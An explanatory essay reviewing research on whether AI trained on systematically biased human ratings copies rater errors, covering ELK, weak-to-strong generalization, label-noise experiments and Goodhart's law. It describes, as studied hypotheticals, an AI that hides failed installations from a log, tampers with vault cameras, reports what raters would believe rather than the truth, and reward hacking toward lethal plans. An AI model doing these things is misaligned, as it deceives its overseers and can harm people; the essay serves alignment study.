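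Some of the argument is less solid. It depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could rig a language so that the intended pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the trivial ones, partly because describing a bias takes many numbers. For instance, irrelevant figures shift what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and that the same person may give different answers if the questions are reordered. There may therefore be no single intended pair to find. The conjecture seems plausible, but the argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

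Still, people work out what others want every day, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. A language model can learn many of these assumptions from text, because people often write about one another's mistakes. It could probably predict that people would say the rater in the example misjudged the dose, but developers still have to decide to use people's judgement as the standard.

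### Assumptions that give an answer

The score that a reward model learns for an answer $x$ is $s(x)=v(x)+b(x)$, where $v$ is what the rater values and $b$ is the rater's bias. The ratings determine only the sum, so any choice of $v$ is consistent with them if $b(x)=s(x)-v(x)$.

Standard RLHF gets a unique answer by setting $b$ to zero and treating all mistakes as random. If raters see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a known positive $\beta$, unlimited comparisons determine the total value of every course of events, up to a constant added to all of them (a known result, restated in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). But a learner that assumes all mistakes are random counts every systematic error as part of what raters value. The assumption fails in exactly the cases that item 20 covers.

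Other assumptions allow for real mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who think ahead for a limited time, act, and then plan again. This lets a system infer goals even from actions that fail. For example, it can infer that someone who walks into a dead end probably didn't want to go there. The model is realistic about shallow planning, but it helps less with a rater who has plenty of time and still believes a false answer.

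Christiano thinks that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. These models probably aren't good enough for designing a city or running a company. This is a problem because developers most want help from AI in the domains where they know least about their own mistakes.

### The translator and the simulator

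Many rating errors come from ignorance, so an AI that told raters what it knows could prevent those errors without any theory of human values. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to tell people what it knows.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they will like. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account, so its internal state contains information about it. The developers therefore add a reporter,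 which reads that internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor places the diamond at certain coordinates, the translator checks whether they are inside the vault and answers accordingly. A human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

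When people are right, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and incur the same penalty in training. But if the raters mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases in a way that the simulator can predict, training penalises the translator on those 50 cases and the simulator on none. This applies item 20's argument about prediction to an AI's answers to questions. After training, whenever the AI finds a trick that people can't see, only the translator reports it.

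Without errors in the ratings, the translator and the simulator fit them equally well, but a learner may still choose the simulator because it is simpler, as Christiano warned. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by three fixed rules. In their example, people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. For large enough objects the simulator is shorter, so a learner that prefers simplicity chooses the wrong reporter.

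The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal for favouring the translator, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a lot without being more honest.

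Christiano and colleagues also describe a test that needs no correct labels. Suppose that for some harmless-looking actions, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People don't understand these actions, and when they see a safe-looking diamond they consider tampering and real safety equally likely. A simulator therefore gives tampering and a safe diamond a 25% probability each, but gives only 0.5% to both together, whereas unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A translator's answers don't show this pattern, so developers could penalise answers that do. But a reporter might learn to simulate a person and then adjust the answers until the pattern disappears.

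These are arguments about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that work however AI turns out. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and distrust any action for which even one reported tampering.

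They also disagree with Yudkowsky about the main difficulty. He puts more weight on errors in the labels, which they consider the easier part. They suggest penalising a reporter only when people are confident that its answer is worse than an alternative, training another AI to point out how people might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the result. They estimate that a reporter that needs 10,000 labels could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, and one that needs a billion about one in a billion. They think extreme care might achieve even that rate, which would be a far stricter standard than current preference data meet, given what researchers have found about length and flattery.

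If Christiano and colleagues are right, the errors blamed in item 20 need not cause failure, because a training process that favoured translation strongly enough could succeed despite a few bad labels.

### Does the AI have the concept at all?

A direct translator can report on something only if the AI's own model represents it. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth pointed out that people care about things in their own model of the world, many of which they never observe directly. You may want a friend abroad to be happy, although you see only the occasional message. For an AI to pursue this, something in its model has to correspond to your friend's happiness, and there is no guarantee that anything will. Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same problem as theirs. In their worst case, the model that predicts best doesn't represent familiar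 concepts such as diamonds and robbers.

Wentworth has also given a reason for optimism, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, very different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world allows only certain good summaries. For example, people can predict where a diamond will be tomorrow without knowing the position of every atom in it. If an AI has the concept of a diamond for the same reason that people do, a developer only has to indicate which concept they mean, and that should be easy. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea. Even if an AI thought in terms of quarks, a few facts might single out diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly.

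Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite some evidence for natural abstractions, a series of studies that found human concepts as linear patterns in language models' internal activity. But what a rater would believe is probably a natural concept too, especially for a system trained on human writing. Christiano and colleagues mention the risk that someone looks for a neuron that represents a diamond and finds one that represents a person thinking there is a diamond. Natural abstractions would make both concepts easy to find, so they don't determine which one training will pick. Wherever raters err, the labels still favour the rater's beliefs. Natural abstractions would be more useful to developers who look inside the model and have some independent way to tell the two concepts apart.

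### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues studied an error that is easier to describe, in which raters judge reasonably but don't see everything. In one of their examples, an AI installs software and the rater sees only a log. The AI can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the AI skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the failure. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer that log to one that shows an error, so the AI learns to hide its failures.

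For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the value that raters would give it on average from what they see. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate it, counting zero whenever they don't, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

Standard RLHF, with unlimited data, finds a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose that this policy isn't truly the best, and that a truly best policy doesn't get the top rating. The RLHF policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. This means that $E^+$ is higher, $E^-$ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when overestimation ($E^+$) rises along with ratings, and "overjustification" when the AI reduces underestimation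 ($E^-$) while lowering real value. For example, an AI might fill the log with details that nobody wants to convince a sceptical rater that it did the work. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

They then asked whether a learner could correct for this if it knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each log. It could in the example with the overlong log, where the ratings and beliefs together determine the true values. It couldn't in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI used the hiding command. The ratings determine only an average value for the two cases, so either could have any value if the other offset it. Even with a perfect model of raters' beliefs, a learner might conclude that people like the hiding command.

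In a small test with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a learner that knew the raters' beliefs. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings, and the other learner found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting didn't determine the raters' values. They also proved that when the ratings do determine the values, a small mistake about the raters' beliefs causes only a small mistake about the values. This is encouraging because nobody will ever know raters' beliefs exactly, but the guarantee gets weaker when the ratings barely distinguish between some outcomes.

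Lang and Forré made the approach more realistic by assuming that people think about a few features of what an AI did, rather than about whole histories of the world. In one of their examples, a rater may miss security holes in code. To illustrate the correction with made-up numbers, suppose that raters give working code 3 points and would take off 5 for a security hole. Working code with a hole then gets −2 if the rater notices the hole and 3 if not. A learner that knows which holes the rater noticed can compare the two scores and recover the penalty of 5.

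A learner that assumes raters notice everything sees the same kind of code sometimes get −2 and sometimes 3. If raters notice half of the holes, the average is 0.5 and the learner infers a penalty of 2.5. If they notice one in ten, it infers a penalty of 0.5, so a shortcut that creates a hole but earns one extra point for simplicity looks worthwhile.

If raters never notice security holes, even a learner with a perfect model of their beliefs can't tell what they think of the holes, because the ratings are consistent with raters either hating or loving them. Lang and Forré conclude that people must at least sometimes notice every kind of problem that can occur, but don't have to understand everything an AI does. This requirement is much weaker than infallibility, but it isn't met if there is a kind of problem that nobody has the concepts to recognise.

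They suggest that another AI could supply the model of raters' beliefs. Developers might prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an early version of a system that still has human blind spots. They call this speculative. It would make the human simulator useful, because a learner needs to predict raters' false beliefs in order to correct for them.

### How much trusted data would it take?

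Instead of modelling beliefs, developers can pay for some trusted ratings, for example from experts who have plenty of time and can see everything the AI did. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few of these expensive ratings with many cheap ones. In the formula $s=v+b$, a trusted rating gives $v$ for one answer, and subtracting it from the ordinary score $s$ gives the bias $b$. To correct the scores of other answers, the learner has to assume that the bias follows a pattern, such as a fixed bonus for confidence.

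For common errors, this need not take much data. In the example with 10,000 ratings, raters approved a confident falsehood in 4% of cases. An expert who rechecks 74 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Measuring the 80% approval rate for confident wrong answers to within about eight points takes around 100 such answers, or roughly 2,000 random rechecks. An expert who already suspects that confidence sways raters can recheck only confident answers, which takes far fewer rechecks.

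Rare errors take many more rechecks to find. If raters are badly wrong about one answer in a million, developers need about three million random rechecks for a 95% chance of finding even one such answer. Missing these errors would hardly change an average over ordinary answers, but a system that searches for highly rated answers may find them anyway.

Trusted ratings also require someone who can tell what the right answer is. Where nobody can, developers have to correct the easy cases and hope the correction carries over to the hard ones. Good results on the easy cases are weak evidence that it does, because a human simulator would also get all of them right.

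## Do trained networks copy the systematic errors of their supervisors?

The reasons given so far for expecting a learner to copy raters' mistakes apply to ideal learners, which have unlimited data or always choose the shortest explanation. Real neural networks may behave differently, which researchers can test by training them on labels they know are wrong. Both sides of the argument over item 20 have cited such experiments, often the same ones.

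Much of that argument took place in the comments on Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Its two characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, disagree about whether training can give an AI the goals its developers intended. Simplicia finds it plausible, "as philosophy", that systematic errors in ratings favour the wrong behaviour. But image classifiers can learn well from data in which wrong labels far outnumber right ones. Simplicia asks why, if that holds for future AI, biased ratings would make it deadly rather than just make it perform slightly worse. A mail carrier interrupts before Doomimir can present any evidence. In the comments, one reader offered item 20 as the standard answer, and Davis admitted not properly understanding it yet.

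### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Simplicia's evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added many random labels for each reliable label in sets of images, then tested the trained networks on clean data. With 100 random labels for each reliable one, a network still recognised 91% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each reliable one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, there were five random labels for each reliable one, and the right category was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

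In the digit experiment, the correct label was still slightly more common than any other. A hundred random labels gave an image of a 3 about ten labels for each digit, and the reliable label raised the count for "3" to about eleven. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels' effects on the network roughly cancel out, while the effect of the extra correct labels accumulates. This takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 reliable labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

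Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version. Suppose there are $K$ categories, a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other categories. The correct label is then the most common one if

$$1-\eta>\frac{\eta}{K-1},\quad\text{which means}\quad \eta<\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

Below this threshold, certain kinds of network approach the best possible accuracy as they get more training data, even if nothing is done to handle the wrong labels. With ten digits, the threshold is 90% wrong labels, and the hardest MNIST test had 89%.

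A rating of "right" or "wrong" has only two categories, so the threshold is 50%. For systematic errors, though, the overall share of wrong labels hardly matters. In the made-up example of 10,000 ratings, raters misjudged 8.75% of all answers, far below the threshold, but they approved 80% of the 500 wrong answers that sounded confident. A learner that can recognise those answers, and gives each kind of answer its most common rating, will approve all 500 and judge the other 9,500 correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. If the same number of errors had been random, its accuracy would have approached 100%.

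A commenter on the dialogue made a similar point with two decks of cards, in an example slightly adapted here. One deck is all zeros and the other is all ones. Someone swaps cards between them until a third of the first deck is ones. If the first deck is then shuffled, the best prediction for every card is still zero, which would also be right for every card of the original deck. If the same cards are instead arranged to repeat in the order zero, zero, one, a good predictor learns the order and is wrong about every third card of the original deck.

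### What the biased labels tested

Rolnick and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST with biased label errors. They used 20 unreliable labels for each reliable one and made some wrong digits more common than others, for instance those that networks most easily confuse with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

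The commenter who first cited this experiment against item 20 argued that mislabelling a digit in a regular way is an error that can be described compactly. If item 20 were right, more of these errors should have made the networks noticeably worse, but over most of the range they didn't.

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, took Doomimir's side in the comments. He pointed out that the correct label in the experiment was always at least as common as the most common wrong one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Item 20 is about cases where raters usually choose the wrong answer, such as a question about a widely believed falsehood, and the experiment included none.

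Wentworth also explained why accuracy barely moved before the tie. Suppose someone relabels a fifth of the 1s as 7s. A network that fits these data gives a 1 about a 20% chance of being a 7. Accuracy depends only on the network's top answer, which is still 1, so the network can learn the error exactly and lose no accuracy. A reward model's scores depend on the probabilities themselves, so bias changes them even when the better answer still scores higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if people prefer the worse of two answers 20% of the time instead of 5%, the better answer's lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.4.

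This can't be the whole explanation because, as another commenter noted, accuracy falls as noise rises even where the correct label is still clearly the most common. With five random labels for each reliable one on ImageNet, the correct category is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one, so a learner with enough data should lose little accuracy. Accuracy probably falls because networks need a larger number of reliable labels as noise rises, as Rolnick and colleagues found on MNIST.

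The first commenter also replied that a network's outputs mean only what people decide they mean. If most 1s have the label "7", the network has just learned a different name for 1s. That is fair when the label changes for a whole category, but raters who approve wrong answers only when the answers sound confident haven't renamed anything. Rolnick and colleagues let the label depend on the correct category but never on the individual image, so they couldn't test errors of this kind.

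Wentworth is right about what the experiment measured, but went too far in suggesting that it confirms item 20, because we would expect almost any learner to drop to 50% at a tie. Wentworth also said that the experiment wasn't very relevant either way, which seems more accurate. The experiment does show that many errors needn't ruin a network.

Human mistakes are usually harder to deal with than random ones. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) added realistic human mistakes to crowdsourced language datasets and found them harder to detect than the artificial noise used in earlier research. But they found that large pretrained language models are good at detecting wrong labels. If you sort examples by how badly a model's predictions fit the labels, the mislabelled ones tend to come first. A model that has already learned a subject may therefore avoid copying some of its supervisor's errors.

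### Small models in place of raters

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a capable model resists its supervisor's systematic errors. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available, so they had small language models supervise large ones.

They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

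They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group, points out in a blog post on the method that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its flaws, would have a PGR of 0.

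The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as strong. Students did worst at reward modelling on human ratings of ChatGPT's answers, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

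Reward modelling is the task closest to item 20, so the poor result matters. But Burns and colleagues treated human preferences as the correct labels, so a student that shared people's liking for long answers would count as right. This task therefore tested only whether students copied a small model's misreadings of those preferences. The language tasks and chess puzzles are better in this respect because their correct answers don't depend on what a rater likes.

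Burns and colleagues found clear signs of copying. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which developers don't have for questions that nobody can judge.

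However, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This was unexpected, because the larger students had more capacity to learn the mistakes and were trained to match the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when data is limited. They expect that training on the supervisor's labels with infinite data would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. That expectation agrees with the argument that the best predictor of the labels reproduces their errors, but the results suggest that real training can stop well short of perfect imitation.

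### Twenty-eight points out of thirty-four

In the comments on Davis's dialogue, Wentworth used these results to estimate how much of a student's error came from its supervisor. Wentworth read rough figures off the graphs for the language tasks and assumed that the supervisor is right 60% of the time. When it is right, the student agrees with it about 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, about 70% of the time. Every task had two possible answers, so a student that agrees with a wrong label is wrong too:

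$$0.4\times 0.7=0.28,\qquad 0.6\times 0.1=0.06.$$

The student is therefore wrong in about 34% of cases, and in 28% of all cases it makes the same mistake as the supervisor. Wentworth concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

The first commenter replied that larger students agree with the supervisor's mistakes less often, so they seem to learn to ignore those mistakes. Another commenter objected that the estimate counts every shared mistake as copied, as if the student would otherwise have been right each time. But some questions are hard for both models, and two similar models would make many of the same mistakes even if both had trained on correct labels.

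This objection is right, and we can correct the estimate with other results from the same experiments. On a subset of the language tasks, strong models trained on correct labels were right 82% of the time on average. Their 18 points of error can't come from a supervisor. Wentworth's student has 34 points of error, so training on the supervisor's labels added a net 16.

A student with 66% accuracy has recovered 6 of the 22 points between its supervisor's 60% and the ceiling of 82%, or 27% of the gap. This is close to the median of about 25% that Burns and colleagues report for the weakest supervisors and the largest students.

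How many of the 28 shared errors the student copied depends on where the 18 points of ordinary error would fall:

| Where the ordinary errors would fall | Ordinary errors where the supervisor is wrong | Shared errors left to explain by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all questions | 7 points | 21 points |
| 6 points where the supervisor is right, the rest where it is wrong | 12 points | 16 points |
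| Only where the supervisor is wrong | 18 points | 10 points |

The middle row seems the most reasonable, since hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, but not always. On that assumption, copying explains about half of the student's errors, compared with over four fifths in Wentworth's estimate. The result is rough, because the calculation mixes means with medians and uses figures from slightly different sets of tasks. Wentworth also warned against taking the original analysis at face value, because it was not done with much care.

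Much of Wentworth's conclusion still holds after the correction. Even the lowest figure in the table means that the student makes many mistakes it would have avoided with correct labels. But larger students copy less, and the estimate doesn't reflect this because it uses one mid-range agreement rate for students of all sizes.

Burns and colleagues also added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradict the supervisor. For the weakest supervisors and largest students, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With the rough figures above, the student's accuracy would rise from 66% to about 78%, so the supervisor's labels would lower its accuracy by only about four points instead of 16. The students also agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes.

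The labels and the pretrained students were the same in both cases, so how much of the supervisor's error a student copied depended on the training process as well as the labels. The added term didn't help on every task, and it made small students slightly worse.

### Errors that are easy to predict

A small model's errors may be unusually hard to learn. Language models learn people's misconceptions from human writing, but the students in these experiments had not been trained to predict a smaller model's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may look better than those from very capable models with human supervisors would. In an appendix, they tested several kinds of error that are easier to predict.

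In one test, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly. The student copied most of the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels that they had flipped at random, with the same overall error rate, it became far more accurate than its labels.

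They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of one of these supervisors. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the random errors were added. As expected, the student had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

One experiment on the language tasks used several sets of labels that had the same error rate but different patterns of error. In one set, the labels of the longest examples were flipped. Students learned this error much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Length is among the best documented biases of human raters, so the labels with errors on the longest examples may be closer to real ratings than those in the main experiment, although no rater is wrong about every long answer.

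In the most extreme test, every example included a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could therefore copy the supervisor without understanding it. The average PGR fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although the term still helped on several tasks.

One commenter considered this appendix the strongest reason to doubt that the main results apply to human raters, and that seems right. In the main experiment, larger students were better at the tasks but not obviously better at predicting their supervisors. Item 20 and Yudkowsky's story about the strawberry concern a system that gets better at both. The experiment in the appendix made the supervisor easy to predict without making the student more capable, and the student copied the supervisor's errors much more. No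 experiment improved both abilities together with a supervisor that makes the kinds of errors people make.

The trend with size may differ for human errors. VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets* reports that higher-capacity models reproduced the pattern of labelling errors in well-known image, text and audio datasets more than smaller models did. One such error was a high note by Ariana Grande labelled as a whistle. These models and tasks differ in many ways from the GPT-4 family, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but it is risky to assume that larger networks generally copy fewer errors.

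### What the student knows and what it answers

A student network that gives its supervisor's wrong answers may still encode the right ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a network's internal activity. Before the large models had any task training, probes trained with correct labels were right 72% of the time on average. After the models had trained on a weak supervisor's labels, similar probes were right 78% of the time. Full training on correct labels reached 82%.

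Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to find inside the network, even though the network's own answers were less accurate. Developers might therefore be able to recover correct answers by probing a model's internals, but they need correct labels to train the probe.

Burns and colleagues also warn that the text their students learned from probably contained many of the test questions, or similar ones, which may have made the right answers too easy to draw out. Future systems may learn things that no person has written down, and weak labels may be less effective at drawing out that knowledge.

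One experiment used image models that had learned from pictures without any category labels. AlexNet, an older network that was right 56.6% of the time, supervised a simple classifier built on the stronger model's features. This student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between its supervisor and that result. Students can therefore outperform a supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. However, people easily recognise these categories, so the test doesn't cover concepts that the raters lack.

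### Stopping before the errors sink in

Later research has mostly treated copying as a problem to reduce. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on a student's errors and attributes the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. It advises against training the strong student too long on the weak supervisor's labels. For models that predict quantities instead of categories, it proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree. A student has to disagree with its supervisor to improve on it, but without those assumptions, a given disagreement may not be an improvement.

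*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that simply filtering out the wrong labels, which seems a more direct solution, can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student does badly on hard ones. This might happen because a weak supervisor makes most of its mistakes on hard questions. The paper therefore proposes improving both the labels and the questions.

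A commenter on Davis's dialogue expected that stopping training at the right time would usually keep performance from getting worse as models become more capable. But the commenter expected performance to level off, because developers would have to stop very early. The commenter also thought developers might turn to other kinds of feedback, such as rewarding results, which could keep improving performance but would occasionally lead to very bad behaviour. Performance could still fall, the commenter added, if models' ability to learn errors improves faster than their ability to learn the task as they grow.

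In these experiments, networks tended to average out random errors. They readily copied systematic errors that were easy to predict, but only partly copied those of a small model whose mistakes were hard for the student to imitate. Errors by human raters probably fall somewhere in between. They are more varied than errors that follow a rule about the longest examples, but a language model has learned far more about people than about another network's blind spots. Finding out where they fall would take experiments with human labels, a reliable record of the truth, and students of increasing ability.

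All these experiments score a network on a fixed set of test questions. Simplicia may well be right that the loss in performance is small on that measure, as it was in the made-up example, where systematic errors lowered the learner's accuracy by five points. Burns and colleagues trained reward models but left out the reinforcement learning step. They leave to future work whether their models would withstand it.

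Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes rare scoring errors matter more. Suppose that 1% of the answers a system can give are wrong but score higher than any correct one. If the system gives one answer at random, it has a 1% chance of giving one of these. If it generates a hundred and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is 63%.

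## What happens when ratings are maximised without limit?

How much damage a search for high ratings does depends on how the raters' errors vary across the answers that a system could give. To compare the possibilities, write the rating of an answer as

$$U = V + E,$$

where $V$ is the answer's value, by whatever standard the developers had in mind, and $E$ is the raters' error. These errors are systematic, so each answer has its own fixed $E$, and a system that has learned the ratings perfectly has learned $U$.

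### Errors unrelated to value

In the mildest case, $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. An answer with rating $u$ and value $v$ must have an error of $u-v$. Among answers rated $u$, the relative frequency of value $v$ is therefore

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}-\frac{(u-v)^2}{2\sigma_E^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $v$, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $v/\sigma_V^2=(u-v)/\sigma_E^2$, and hence

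$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

If value and error each have variance 1, about one answer in 430 has a rating of 4 or more. An answer rated exactly 4 has an average value of 2, and the other two points are error. Such an answer is still much better than average, and answers with higher ratings are, on average, better still.

This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a slightly more general formula and notes that true quality would always rise with the score if this were the only problem. A perfect maximiser of such ratings would disappoint its developers but not harm them. If raters' errors were all like this, item 20's conclusion would be false.

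### A few enormous errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed one, like that of the sizes of financial losses, their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential.

Suppose that value is still normal with variance 1, and that raters judge 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly. On the remaining answers, they overrate by more than $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. If a system gives a random answer from those rated above some threshold, its average value is as follows:

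| Threshold for the rating | Average value of the answers above it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Up to about 3, a high rating usually means a good answer. Beyond that, excellent answers are so rare that nearly every high rating comes from a large error, which carries almost no information about the answer's value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general for error that is independent of value. If value has a finite mean and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value returns to what it would be without selection as the selection threshold rises. If the error instead has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews similar results and emphasises the comparison between the two tails. Optimisation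 stays useful when value has the heavier tail.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up with a system no better than one that answers at random, which wastes a lot of money but causes no deaths. It is also unclear whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that an open reward model's scores for 16,000 generated answers were roughly normally distributed. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but doubt that the errors are independent of value.

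### Errors that hide a disaster

If rating errors depend on an answer's true value, even small, normally distributed errors can spoil the result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which raters judge every answer perfectly unless its value is between −1 and 1, where their errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest ratings then go almost entirely to mediocre answers that raters greatly overrated. Kwa and colleagues say that average value tends to 0 in the limit, but with these numbers it tends to 1, because answers near the top of the range need less overrating to reach a given rating. In either case, selecting for ever higher ratings eventually stops improving the answers.

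Picking the highest-rated option becomes dangerous if raters are reliable about ordinary options but badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose raters judge nearly all plans perfectly, but one plan in a million is a disaster with a value of −1,000, and raters would give it a 10, more than any ordinary plan is likely to get. A system that picks plans at random loses 0.001 points on average to disasters. If it draws 100 plans and keeps the highest-rated, the average value is about 2.4. With 10,000 plans it is about −6, and with a million it is about −630. A system that can search all the plans always chooses a disaster.

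*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy (a score that stands in for the real goal) until the system does worse on the real goal than the policy it started from. By that definition, the hidden disaster causes reward hacking. Independent normal errors never do, and neither do independent heavy-tailed errors, which only return the system to its starting performance.

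This makes it possible to state what "that kills them" requires. Let $d$ be a lethal plan and $s$ the harmless plan with the highest rating. A maximiser of ratings prefers $d$ only if

$$E(d)-E(s) \;>\; V(s)-V(d).$$

Maximising ratings leads to a harmful result only if the raters' mistake is larger than the harm. A preference for long answers is far too small a mistake. But if raters don't notice the harm at all, their mistake is automatically as large as the harm. An engineer who approves a water-treatment plant design with a fatal flaw that nobody could spot is wrong by the full value of the lives that would be lost.

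The argument in item 20 therefore holds only if there is a lethal plan that the system could carry out, raters would miss the harm and otherwise like the plan better than any harmless one, and the search is thorough enough to find it. Yudkowsky argues for premises like these elsewhere on the list that MIRI hosts. In item 28 he says that a powerful AI searches options that people never consider. In item 36 he compares people faced with a superintelligence's plan to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner, who could study every part without understanding why cold air comes out.

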